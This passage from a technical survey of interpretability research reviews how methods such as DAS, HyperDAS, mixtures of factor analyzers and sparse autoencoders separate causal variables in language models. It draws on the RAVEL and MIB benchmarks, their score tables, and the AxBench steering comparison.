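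The rise in Iso could also come from attention copying information from the city's token to later tokens as the computation proceeds. Once the model has copied the language onward, a swap at the city's token can no longer affect the copy, so Iso could rise even if the attributes in that token's vector were as mixed as before.

Later experiments on other 32-layer Llama models found similar depths. *Bucketing the Good Apples* used multi-task DAS to separate language from the other five city attributes in Llama-3.1-8B and got its best alignment at layer 14. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the peak for cities around layer 15 in Llama3-8B.

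### Attributes that stayed together

Ordinary DAS failed to separate many city attributes. Its continent feature, for example, also changed the timezone 62% of the time, and its features for other attributes tended to change both continent and timezone. This is partly because most timezone answers in the data begin with a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow".

Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects but could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. These pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods. Continent and language, however, could be separated.

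The Iso score understates such a failure. A city has five attributes besides latitude, so a latitude feature that always changed longitude too but left the other four unchanged would still have an Iso score of 80%. Multi-task DAS has Iso scores of 91.4% for latitude and 93.1% for longitude, but it changes each of them in fewer than half of the swaps that should change it.

It is unclear whether these attributes are inseparable or only hard to separate. The agreement between the five methods suggests that the cause lies in the model or the data. This is not strong evidence, because all five exchange a linear subspace at the same token and would miss an attribute that the model encodes non-linearly or spreads over several tokens.

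Facts about the world could also link attributes. Most countries have one main language, so a model can often infer a city's language from its country. If Llama2-7B does this, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL would count that as an error, since the correct answer under its hypothesis is still French. The hypothesis is that the attributes are parallel, as in the causal model that Mueller and colleagues drew for their version of the task. In that causal model, the network looks up continent, country and language separately and then outputs the requested one. A low Iso for country could therefore mean that this hypothesis is wrong, even if the method found exactly the variable the network uses.

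This explanation doesn't fit latitude and longitude, since neither can be worked out from the other. But both answers are numbers, so their features may include part of whatever the model uses to produce numbers.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how far a model's attributes can be separated, so RAVEL has no known maximum score. A success shows that two attributes can be separated on the test data, but after a failure it's still possible that a better method could separate them. Later improvements on RAVEL are therefore informative about the models as well as the methods.

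### HyperDAS: learning where to swap

The original methods all worked at a token that the researchers had picked. HyperDAS trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose both the tokens and the subspace. It works within one layer of Llama3-8B at a time:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description such as "the country of a city", together with the hidden vectors that Llama produces for the base and counterfactual prompts. It condenses them into a single vector.
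2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token, and also the option of leaving the base token alone.
3. It computes another vector $\mathbf{v}$ and uses it to reflect a fixed set of 128 perpendicular directions, by multiplying them by $I - 2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top/\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{v}$. A reflection keeps the directions perpendicular, so the result is a valid subspace for a swap.
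4. It exchanges that subspace between the paired tokens.

The table gives Cause and Iso for each entity type, in that order, with the average Disentangle score in the last row. Each method uses its best layer between 10 and 15. The symmetric version must treat the base and counterfactual prompts alike when selecting tokens.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
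| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

Most of HyperDAS's gain comes from cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, it changes the target no more often than multi-task DAS does. Multi-task DAS, which had earlier failed with verbs, changes the right verb attribute 74.3% of the time in Llama3-8B, compared with 8.8% for unseen verbs in Llama2-7B. The model and the layer both differ, so it isn't clear which matters, but the earlier failure evidently didn't reflect a general limit on separating verb attributes.

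A method this flexible can also score well without finding features that separate the attributes. If the hypernetwork could detect which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could swap effectively whenever that attribute matched the target and do nothing otherwise. Both Cause and Iso would then be high. Sun and colleagues prevented this by withholding from the hypernetwork the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

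They also had to restrict how it pairs tokens. During training, a base token can receive a blend of several counterfactual tokens, but the final test allows only one-to-one pairs. On occupations, three versions that differed in how strongly training penalized loose pairings all scored about 94% with blended swaps. Two failed the one-to-one test, one because it had no penalty and the other because its penalty was too strong. The high blended scores came from mixing hidden vectors, which is closer to steering the model than to finding a variable in it.

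HyperDAS's choice of tokens raises a further doubt. For three-token city names, it takes the attribute from the last token of the counterfactual name at least 95% of the time, but usually inserts it at the second-to-last token of the base name. If a location really stores the country, reading the country and changing it should work in the same place. The symmetric version adds this requirement to test how much of the improvement remains. Its Disentangle score for cities is 83.9, slightly above the 82.4 without the requirement, so the gain on cities looks sound. For verbs, the score falls from 96.0 to 62.6, well below multi-task DAS. When Sun and colleagues trained one symmetric hypernetwork on all entity types together, it scored 54.8, mostly by leaving answers unchanged.

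HyperDAS probably did not separate latitude from longitude. Its vectors $\mathbf{v}$ for the two are nearly parallel, so their subspaces are nearly the same. Its high Iso for cities, 93.9%, is compatible with this. If swapping either one always changed the other, but swaps had no other side effects, Iso averaged equally over the six attributes would still be 93.3%.

Training HyperDAS for one epoch on the country attribute of cities took about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS. HyperDAS is also limited to linear features, like the methods it improves on.

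### Regions of hidden-vector space

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, took a different approach with a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA). It describes the hidden vectors as a set of clusters, each with its own center and a few directions along which its members vary:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu}_k + W_k\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the center of cluster $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, and $\mathbf{z}$ gives the vector's position along them. Training fits the clusters to the data without labels. A learned mask then determines whether a swap exchanges the cluster, some of the local coordinates, or both. A swap can move a city's vector from one region of the space to another, which a fixed subspace doesn't represent directly.

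The experiment covers only continent, language and country, the subset of city attributes that Mueller and colleagues use. The scores are accuracies in percent, in that order.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 70.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 74.0 / 57.0 / 54.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 71.7 / 58.9 / 56.1 | 70.6 / 56.8 / 57.6 |
| Binary masking | 69.7 / 58.0 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 63.1 / 60.4 |
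| MFA | 85.7 / 64.0 / 60.0 | 81.6 / 67.3 / 62.8 |
| DAS | 84.2 / 69.7 / 67.7 | 81.1 / 69.1 / 64.1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, MFA scores within two points of DAS on every attribute, although its clusters were fitted without counterfactual outputs. On Gemma-2-2B, it scores well below DAS on language and country. Its small leads on continent mean little, because Shafran and colleagues report scores from their best settings on the validation data and copied the other methods' scores from the 2025 benchmark. Country and language, which were hard to separate in Llama2-7B, score lower than continent for every method in both models.

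The RAVEL results don't show whether a city's attributes, such as its continent, are better described as regions that its vector lies in or as directions. Swapping only the cluster centers in Gemma-2-2B gave scores of 86, 64 and 59, nearly the same as the full method, and Shafran and colleagues infer that the centers hold most of the information. But they also tested a single factor analyzer, which has one center for all inputs and can represent differences between cities only through its directions, and it matched the mixture on RAVEL. On the multiple-choice task in the same study, the mixture did much better than the single analyzer, with 80.2% against 35.0% on Gemma.

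### Comparing later scores

Several other recent papers report results on RAVEL, but they use different parts of it and sometimes different measures. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* follows the 2025 benchmark's procedure and reports interchange intervention accuracy. Its method trains on the model's own answer probabilities instead of correct answers. It scores below DAS for every model and attribute tested, and above the other published methods in all cases but one. The paper attributes the gap with DAS to the weak training signal from the model's probabilities, which on RAVEL are spread over many answers.

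SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL designed for Gemma-2-2B. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that this version takes attributes in pairs and searches for features whose deletion changes the answer about one but not the other. It also uses RAVEL's terms differently from the original. Its "disentangle" score measures whether the second attribute stays the same, which Huang and colleagues call Iso, while its "isolation" score combines that measurement with whether the first attribute changes. A feature that does nothing can therefore get a high disentangle score in SAEBench.

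| Work | Model | Part of RAVEL | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | five entity types | average of Cause and Iso |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama3-8B | five entity types | average of Cause and Iso |
| Shafran and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | three city attributes | accuracy on validation data |
| SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B | pairs of attributes | separate and combined scores after deleting features |

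The fair comparison for HyperDAS's 84.7 is the 76.0 that multi-task DAS reached on the same model. The original study's 60.1 for multi-task DAS came from a different model, so the gap between 60.1 and 84.7 doesn't measure progress.

Even within one version of the test, interpreting a good score requires a suitable control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some components frozen during training did about as well on RAVEL as fully trained ones. The fully trained autoencoders' scores therefore can't be evidence that training those components found the features the model uses.

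## The causal variable track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The methods tested on RAVEL are hard to rank because researchers ran them on different models, used different parts of the data and sometimes measured different things. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, sets the models, data and metrics in advance. In its causal variable track, every method starts from the same high-level causal model and is tested on the same pairs of inputs. A separate track compares methods for finding circuits, which are the components and connections that a model needs for a task.

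### What a submission contains

MIB supplies the hypothesis, so a team only has to propose an alignment. For each causal variable, the team uploads files containing a trained featurizer, its inverse, and the indices of the features that are supposed to hold the variable, according to Arad and colleagues, who organized a competition on the benchmark. The team also specifies the location by layer and token. If the right token differs from prompt to prompt, the team can add a short program that finds it.

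The evaluation then runs interchange interventions on the listed features. For most tasks the score is IIA, averaged over several sets of counterfactual inputs. The test is the same however the team obtained its featurizer, whether it is a rotation trained on counterfactual outputs or an autoencoder trained without labels.

Anyone can download the training, validation and public test data. Most tasks also have a private test set, which a team can use only by submitting its files to the online leaderboard. With only the public test set, a team could try many settings and report the one that happened to score best. The private test set for one task also uses names and objects that never occur in the public data.

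A private test can detect a featurizer that fits only particular questions, but it is less useful for detecting one that relies on something all the questions share, such as their wording. The transfer tests on Alpaca addressed that problem by changing the prompts, which a private test in the same format as the training data doesn't do.

### Models and tasks

The track uses Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Mueller and colleagues focused on tasks that a given model gets right at least 75% of the time, since a model that fails a task probably doesn't follow the hypothesized algorithm. One exception is the test for a carried digit in Gemma, which gets only 65% of the additions right.

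| Task | Causal variables | Training examples | Test examples (public / private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice about colors | position of the answer, answer letter | 110 | 50 / 50 |
| ARC (Easy) | position of the answer, answer letter | 2,251 | 1,188 / 1,188 |
| Indirect objects | a name, its position | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Two-digit addition | carried digit | 34,400 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
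| City attributes from RAVEL | continent, country, language | 100,000 | 1,000 in total |

The first two tasks both use multiple-choice questions. The color questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether a model can handle the format. The ARC questions come from grade-school science exams, and the model has to know the answer. Comparing the two can show whether a model handles the options in the same way when it also has to recall a fact.

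### The position of the answer and its letter

One of the color questions reads "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and offers four options: A is gray, B is black, C is white and D is brown. The high-level causal model answers in two steps:

1. Find the option with the right color. Brown is in fourth place, so the position variable takes the value "fourth".
2. Read the letter next to that option, which is D.

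Suppose the counterfactual asks the same question but has the options Q for gray, R for brown, S for black and T for white. Its position variable is "second" and its answer letter is R.

| What the swap transfers | Output on the base |
|---|---|
| Position of the answer | B |
| Answer letter | R |
| Neither | D |

If the swap transfers the position, the later layers retrieve the second letter in the base's list, which is B. Neither prompt has B as its answer, so copying an answer can't produce it. The belief experiment on Llama-3-70B relied on the same idea when a swap produced "beer", which was the answer to neither story. An output of R would mean that the swapped features carried the letter itself, because R isn't among the base's options.

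The pair separates the two variables only because it changes both the order and the letters. If the counterfactual had kept the letters A to D and only moved brown to second place, swapping either variable would give B, and a swap that copied the whole answer would pass as a position swap. If it had kept the order and only changed the letters, the position would be the same in both inputs, so the right output would still be D and a swap that did nothing would pass. An average over different kinds of pairs can hide a failure on the one kind that distinguishes the hypotheses, as happened with the carried digit in Llama.

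Finding the position is also more informative than finding the answer letter, because the position is an intermediate step in the model's computation. Patching in the full vector at the last token of the last layer is guaranteed to transfer the letter but not the position, which the model has already converted into a letter by then.

### Two cues for an indirect object

In another task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced this task in a 2023 study of GPT-2 small, and many later studies have used it.

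To avoid answering "John", a model has to keep track of which name is repeated. It could store the name itself or the name's position in the opening clause, where John comes second. MIB has a variable for each. Since there are only two names, marking the repeated one also identifies the right answer. Each layer has several attention heads, and MIB swaps features in the outputs of individual heads.

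The two cues agree in every ordinary sentence, but a swap can make them conflict. In the counterfactual "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", the repeated name is still John, but John is now the first name. If a swap transfers only the position into the base, the name cue still counts against John, while the position cue now counts against the base's first name, Mary.

What should the model say? The hypothesis that it uses both cues doesn't settle this until we know how strong each cue is. The model might still answer "Mary", only with less confidence, and IIA would register no change at all. MIB therefore has the high-level model predict a number, the difference between the logits of the two names:

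$$d = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = w_0 + w_{\mathrm{name}}\,t + w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,p$$

Here $t$ is +1 if the name cue favors Mary and −1 if it favors John, and $p$ does the same for the position cue. The weights come from fitting the formula to the language model. For example, if $w_0 = 0$, $w_{\mathrm{name}} = 1$ and $w_{\mathrm{pos}} = 2$, the predicted difference is 3 on the unaltered base, −1 after a position swap, 1 after a name swap, and −3 after both.

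The score is the squared gap between the predicted and actual differences, averaged over pairs. If the actual difference after the position swap were 0.5, that pair would contribute (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25. Lower is better, the reverse of IIA. The error also depends on the scale of a model's logits. Doubling every logit, along with the weights, would quadruple the error without making the alignment worse, so these scores can't be averaged with the percentages from other tasks or compared directly between models.

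Some of the error has nothing to do with the featurizer. Two names can have different logits simply because one is more common, and the formula doesn't account for that. So it is more useful to compare a method's error with that of other methods on the same model, and with the error when nothing is swapped.

### Baseline scores on multiple choice

Mueller and colleagues ran five baselines: DAS, the full vector, and masking on the original coordinates, on principal components, and on SAE features. Each cell below gives the IIA in percent, first averaged over layers and then at the best layer. There are no SAE scores for Qwen-2.5.

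| Variable and model | DAS | Masking | Masking on PCA | Masking on SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, Gemma-2 | 95 / 97 | 84 / 99 | 57 / 96 | 73 / 90 | 61 / 100 |
| Letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 65 / 99 | 80 / 99 | 77 / 100 |
| Letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 / 95 | 46 / 94 | 22 / 76 | – | 35 / 99 |
| Position, Gemma-2 | 77 / 93 | 63 / 84 | 52 / 81 | 51 / 65 | 44 / 77 |
| Position, Llama-3.1 | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 74 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
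| Position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 / 100 | 60 / 99 | 54 / 100 | – | 49 / 99 |

DAS has the highest layer average in every row, often by a wide margin. At the best layer, however, the full vector matches or beats DAS on the answer letter in all three models, and masking the original coordinates does so in two. Most of these differences are tiny, since in a test of 50 questions the gap between 99 and 97 is one question. Even so, someone who only needs to find a place where the answer letter can be swapped doesn't need to train a rotation.

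The methods differ more on position. In Llama-3.1, DAS scores 91, masking 73 and the full vector 68. In Gemma-2, the scores are 93, 84 and 77. The full vector presumably scores lower than DAS because it also carries over other information, such as the letter, some of which DAS can leave out. The gap between DAS and masking suggests that the models spread the position over many coordinates.

On Qwen-2.5, by contrast, all four methods tested, including the full vector, score 99 or 100 for position at their best layers. Somewhere in this model, the hidden vector must therefore carry the position of the answer and almost nothing else that affects the output. These scores are good evidence that Qwen uses the variable, but they don't help compare featurizers, because even the full vector does this well.

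### What a layer average measures

The best layer's score shows whether a method can find the variable in at least one layer. The layer average also depends on how many layers the method finds it in, so layers where the variable may not exist at the tokens tested can lower the method's score. Nobody knows the highest possible average. In the equality network, the last hidden layer couldn't support a successful linear swap, so the average would have understated the performance of a method that found the variable perfectly in the first layer.

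For the answer letter in Gemma-2, DAS has an average score of 95 and a best score of 97. These are so close that DAS must do well in nearly all of the model's 26 layers, including those where the model can't yet have worked out the answer. The last token can hardly carry the right letter that early, so the early successes probably come from the token where the letter stands in the prompt. Exchanging D for R there is almost the same as editing the question, and it would work in any model that can read the options. A high average for the letter can therefore reflect quite different processes in different layers.

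The size of the subspaces is another reason for caution. For the multiple-choice variables, DAS exchanged half of the residual stream's dimensions. In Gemma-2 2B, that is 1,152 of 2,304 dimensions, which required learning about 2.7 million numbers from 110 training questions. The scores come from questions outside the training set, so DAS didn't simply memorize, but half of the vector only loosely describes where a model stores one of four positions. By comparison, the boundary checks in Alpaca took up 5% to 10% of the vector.

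Mueller and colleagues suspected that the training set is too small for PCA, but PCA reaches 96 and 99 for the answer letter at the best layers of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The small training set may therefore hurt PCA only in layers where the letter depends on directions in which the training vectors vary little.

### Baseline scores on city attributes

MIB's version of RAVEL keeps three city attributes and has far more training data.

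| Attribute and model | DAS | Masking | Masking on PCA | Masking on SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 / 85 | 66 / 71 | 63 / 70 | 64 / 72 | 48 / 62 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 / 67 | 53 / 65 | 47 / 53 | 49 / 56 | 49 / 57 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 / 70 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 45 / 56 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 62 / 74 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
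| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 / 64 | 53 / 59 | 48 / 54 | 50 / 57 | 47 / 53 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 53 / 57 | 55 / 57 | 47 / 57 |

Here DAS leads both at the best layer and on average, which it did not do for the answer letter. Swapping everything the model represents about a city changes more than the one attribute being tested, so a method that can swap only part of the representation has an advantage. Country is the hardest of the three attributes for DAS in both models, which is consistent with earlier methods having difficulty separating country from language.

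Mueller and colleagues' scores don't quite support their description of SAE features as the worst option apart from the full vector. Averaged across layers, SAE features beat principal components for all six combinations of attribute and model, though only by one to three points, and for three of the four multiple-choice combinations. At the best layer, principal components do better on multiple choice, scoring 81 against 65 for position in Gemma-2.

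Their main criticism of SAEs is better supported. Masking the original coordinates has a higher layer average than masking SAE features in all ten comparisons, so the SAE features were no better as units than the coordinates the model already had. For position, the SAE's best scores are even lower than the full vector's, at 65 against 77 in Gemma-2 and 65 against 68 in Llama-3.1. These swaps leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error at its base value, so even a mask that selects every feature transfers less than the full vector does.

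### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track, with two methods that both extend DAS.

The more elaborate one, the *non-linear featurizer*, adds a small neural network to the step in which DAS combines features. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

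$$\mathbf{u} = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \tanh(W_d\mathbf{u}),$$

where $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler *orthogonal non-linear projection* leaves out the matrices and applies only tanh. The table gives layer average and best layer, as before.

| Model and variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
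|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 / 83 | 84 / 89 | 83 / 89 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 / 64 | 70 / 79 | 70 / 78 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 / 70 | 72 / 79 | 72 / 79 |
| Llama-3.1, answer letter | 94 / 100 | – | 95 / 100 |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 77 / 91 | – | 81 / 94 |
| Qwen-2.5, answer letter | 86 / 95 | 90 / 98 | 89 / 98 |
| Qwen-2.5, answer position | 78 / 100 | 78 / 100 | 81 / 100 |

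The gains on city attributes are large. The best score for country, where DAS did worst, rises by 15 points. Layer averages on multiple choice improve by at most four points, and the orthogonal method does no better than DAS for a carried digit. Mueller and colleagues had offered DAS as an upper reference point for other featurizers, but these results show that higher scores are possible.

The non-linear featurizer and the orthogonal version score almost the same, although Arad and colleagues call the non-linear featurizer the best-performing method. On city attributes, the orthogonal version ties or leads by one point everywhere, and on Qwen-2.5 each method leads on one variable. The extra matrices apparently contribute little, so most of the improvement must come from something the two methods share. That could be tanh, the number of dimensions or another training setting, since the organizers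 credit both low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

It is also unclear whether the gains come from variables that the models encode non-linearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the added network operates only during training. If the final test swaps an ordinary linear subspace, a higher score means the usual DAS training missed a better subspace of the same kind. The organizers also warn that a flexible featurizer might learn the causal variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. Arad's team submitted no scores for Gemma-2, ARC or indirect objects.

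### Searching without training at every location

A DAS search requires training a separate rotation for each layer, token and variable. In 2026, *PLOT* proposed a less compute-intensive way to decide where to look, and tested it on MIB's color questions with Gemma-2 2B. The method compares the effects of swaps in the high-level model with the effects of swaps in the network.

In the box example, swapping the position in the high-level model changes the answer from D to B. *PLOT* records this effect as +1 for B and −1 for D, and the effect of a letter swap as +1 for R and −1 for D. It then swaps the vector at some location in Gemma and records how the output probabilities change. Suppose 0.7 of the probability moves from D to B. The squared distance between this effect and the position effect is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The squared distance to the letter effect is 0.7² + 1² + 0.3² = 1.58, so this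 location looks much more like the position variable.

When there are many pairs, variables and locations, *PLOT* matches variables to locations using *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another by moving its mass the least total distance. One variable can be matched to several locations with different weights, and a variant can leave irrelevant locations nearly unused. *PLOT* can also match in stages, first to whole layers or tokens and then to groups of coordinates or principal components within the best ones.

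The matched locations then define an intervention. If $P_j$ keeps the part of a vector that belongs to location $j$, and the weights $\pi_j$ add up to 1, then for locations within one hidden vector

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + \lambda\sum_j \pi_j P_j(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_b).$$

The number of locations and the strength $\lambda$ are whichever give the highest IIA on a separate set of pairs. With four locations of equal weight, $\lambda = 1$ moves each a quarter of the way to its counterfactual value, and $\lambda = 4$ is an ordinary swap. At strengths that don't produce a swap, the vector has values that come from neither input. A success then shows that the location can control the output, which is a slightly weaker result than a successful swap.

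On the color questions, the version of *PLOT* that uses principal components came within 3.5 percentage points of a full DAS search without any gradient descent. Using *PLOT* only to choose the location and then training DAS there gave nearly the accuracy of the full search in about a twentieth of the time. *PLOT* still needs supervision, because it uses the high-level model's predictions to compute the effects it matches. Like DAS, it therefore requires a hypothesis.

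Shafran and colleagues compared the mixture of factor analyzers, which needs no hypothesis to learn its regions, with masking of the original coordinates. The mixture outperformed masking in five of the six comparisons on city attributes, but in neither of the two on multiple choice.

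## Whether sparse autoencoder features match known variables

Single coordinates of a hidden vector are hard to interpret because each often responds to many unrelated concepts, and a concept often affects many of them. Researchers hope that sparse autoencoder features are the units in which the network computes. If so, researchers could find causal variables without first guessing what those variables are.

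If SAE features match known variables, and a network has a variable for a city's country, then swapping some small set of features should change the country and little else. That set should also work better than the original coordinates, and nearly as well as a subspace that DAS learns for that variable. In the 2025 benchmark, however, SAE features did worse than the original coordinates.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

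Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four publicly available autoencoders on two city attributes from RAVEL. OpenAI's autoencoder keeps only the most active features for each vector. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. Apollo Research trained the other two to keep GPT-2's output nearly the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and trained one of them to preserve the hidden vectors in later layers as well.

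GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so the prompts included five solved examples. Only 40 cities had one-token names and a country and continent that the model predicted correctly. These cities give 1,600 ordered pairs for each attribute. The researchers trained binary masks to change the country without changing the continent, or the reverse. They did this for each autoencoder's features, the original coordinates, and a rotation that DAS learned together with its mask.

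Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers about the country, then the continent. When the swap targets the country, the correct answers are the counterfactual city's country and the base city's continent.

| Features | Layer 1, country swap | Layer 1, continent swap | Layer 5, country swap | Layer 5, continent swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 99 / 94 | 98 / 91 | 99 / 93 |
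| Original coordinates | 96 / 46 | 97 / 48 | 97 / 49 | 98 / 46 |
| OpenAI | 95 / 51 | 97 / 49 | 88 / 53 | 91 / 48 |
| Bloom | 49 / 36 | 52 / 37 | 79 / 48 | 79 / 45 |
| Apollo, output only | 84 / 24 | 81 / 24 | 66 / 22 | 61 / 18 |
| Apollo, output and later layers | 86 / 33 | 82 / 32 | 66 / 22 | 61 / 18 |

On the average of the two numbers, DAS scores 94 to 96, the original coordinates score 71 to 73, and OpenAI's features score 70 to 73. The other autoencoders score between 39 and 64. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only OpenAI's autoencoder does as well as the original coordinates and that no autoencoder comes close to DAS.

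A mask that doesn't separate country from continent at all could still average about 72. At layer 1, the mask on the original coordinates swapped 89% of them to change the country and only 12% to change the continent, so it transferred almost everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second. In both cases, the country came out right nearly every time and the continent about half the time, probably when both cities were on the same continent. The results for OpenAI's features look much the same, so matching the coordinates' score is not evidence of even partial separation.

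DAS got both attributes right more than 90% of the time, so a linear subspace can change one attribute without changing the other. An autoencoder whose features spanned the same subspaces would do equally well. But the training and test pairs use the same 40 cities, and a rotation of a 768-dimensional vector has enough parameters to fit each city individually, so the result doesn't establish that these subspaces would work for other cities. The comparison between SAE features and the original coordinates is fairer, because both used masks trained on the same cities.

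### Comparing autoencoders with one another

The four GPT-2 autoencoders differ in too many ways to show which design choices matter. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, each with 4,000 to 65,000 features, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. RAVEL is one of the benchmark's eight measures.

They describe their RAVEL test as an interchange intervention on features chosen by a trained mask. As in the original benchmark, the score is the average of Cause and Iso.

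Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together in a nested hierarchy, did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity, and the standard ReLU design did worst. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct the hidden vector less accurately than some of the designs they beat, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better separation of attributes.

RAVEL scores were also higher when more than 400 features were active at once, whereas researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity may force several concepts into one feature. If so, the sparsity meant to make features interpretable also makes them worse causal variables.

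These comparisons rank autoencoders against each other, and even a consistent ranking need not show that any of them found the network's variables. When *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated the RAVEL test five times on one autoencoder, the disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The score for changing the target attribute averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so two single runs would have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Among four similar Matryoshka designs, a different one did best on this second score with each of three training seeds. The paper could not check either score against known features, because its synthetic data contains no cities or countries.

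An autoencoder can also score well on RAVEL without fully trained features. The partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The mask seems to select usable combinations of features that training has barely changed.

### Rebuilding a DAS subspace from a few features

A low score for SAE features can mean that the network has no such variable at the place tested. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, presented at ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by starting where DAS has already succeeded. Its method, causal sparse distillation, has three steps:

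1. Train DAS to find a subspace for the variable.
2. Take an existing autoencoder for the same layer, without retraining it, and look for a small set of features whose exchange has the same effect.
3. Compare the two. If DAS succeeds on 90% of swaps and the restricted version on 72%, for instance, 80% of the effect has survived.

The study first calibrated the method on 16 synthetic settings where the right features are known. Some included distractors, which are features that tend to be active along with the right ones but don't carry the variable. In those settings, a version with an L1 penalty identified exactly the right features (an F1 score of 1.00), while binary masking and the difference of means failed.

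The GPT-2 study and the 2025 benchmark both used binary masking to choose SAE features, so its failure means they may have missed better sets. But a mask can include distractors and still produce the right output, so choosing the wrong set doesn't always lower the IIA.

On Gemma and Qwen models, how much of the effect survived depended on the location in the model and the autoencoder. Two properties of the autoencoder's decoder predicted it well. One is how closely the directions of the best few features line up with the DAS subspace, and the other is the decoder's *stable rank*, which measures how evenly its directions spread over the space. Together they predicted each case from all the others with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. A companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, reports 0.80 when the prediction had to carry over to a model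 left out of the fit. Model size alone gave −2.00, which is much worse than always guessing the average.

The first of these properties is closely related to what it predicts. If a few features span most of the DAS subspace, swapping them should reproduce most of the effect of swapping the subspace. The finding is still useful because it lets a researcher estimate from the geometry whether an autoencoder suits a variable before searching for features.

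On multiple-choice questions, the selected features worked better than a control set of equally many random features at the places where DAS worked. On RAVEL, random features could do about as well, so a high recovery score there was not evidence that the method had found meaningful features. Random features may do well on RAVEL because a swap that changes nothing gets about half marks.

The study also found a place in a 27-billion-parameter model where DAS worked but a small set of SAE features did not. A linear swap could access the variable there, but the autoencoder's features described it poorly.

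### Steering and the AxBench exchange

The best-known dispute about the usefulness of SAE features concerns *steering*, changing a hidden vector to push a model's text toward some concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

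The benchmark tests detection and steering. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model separately scores whether the generated text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

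| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
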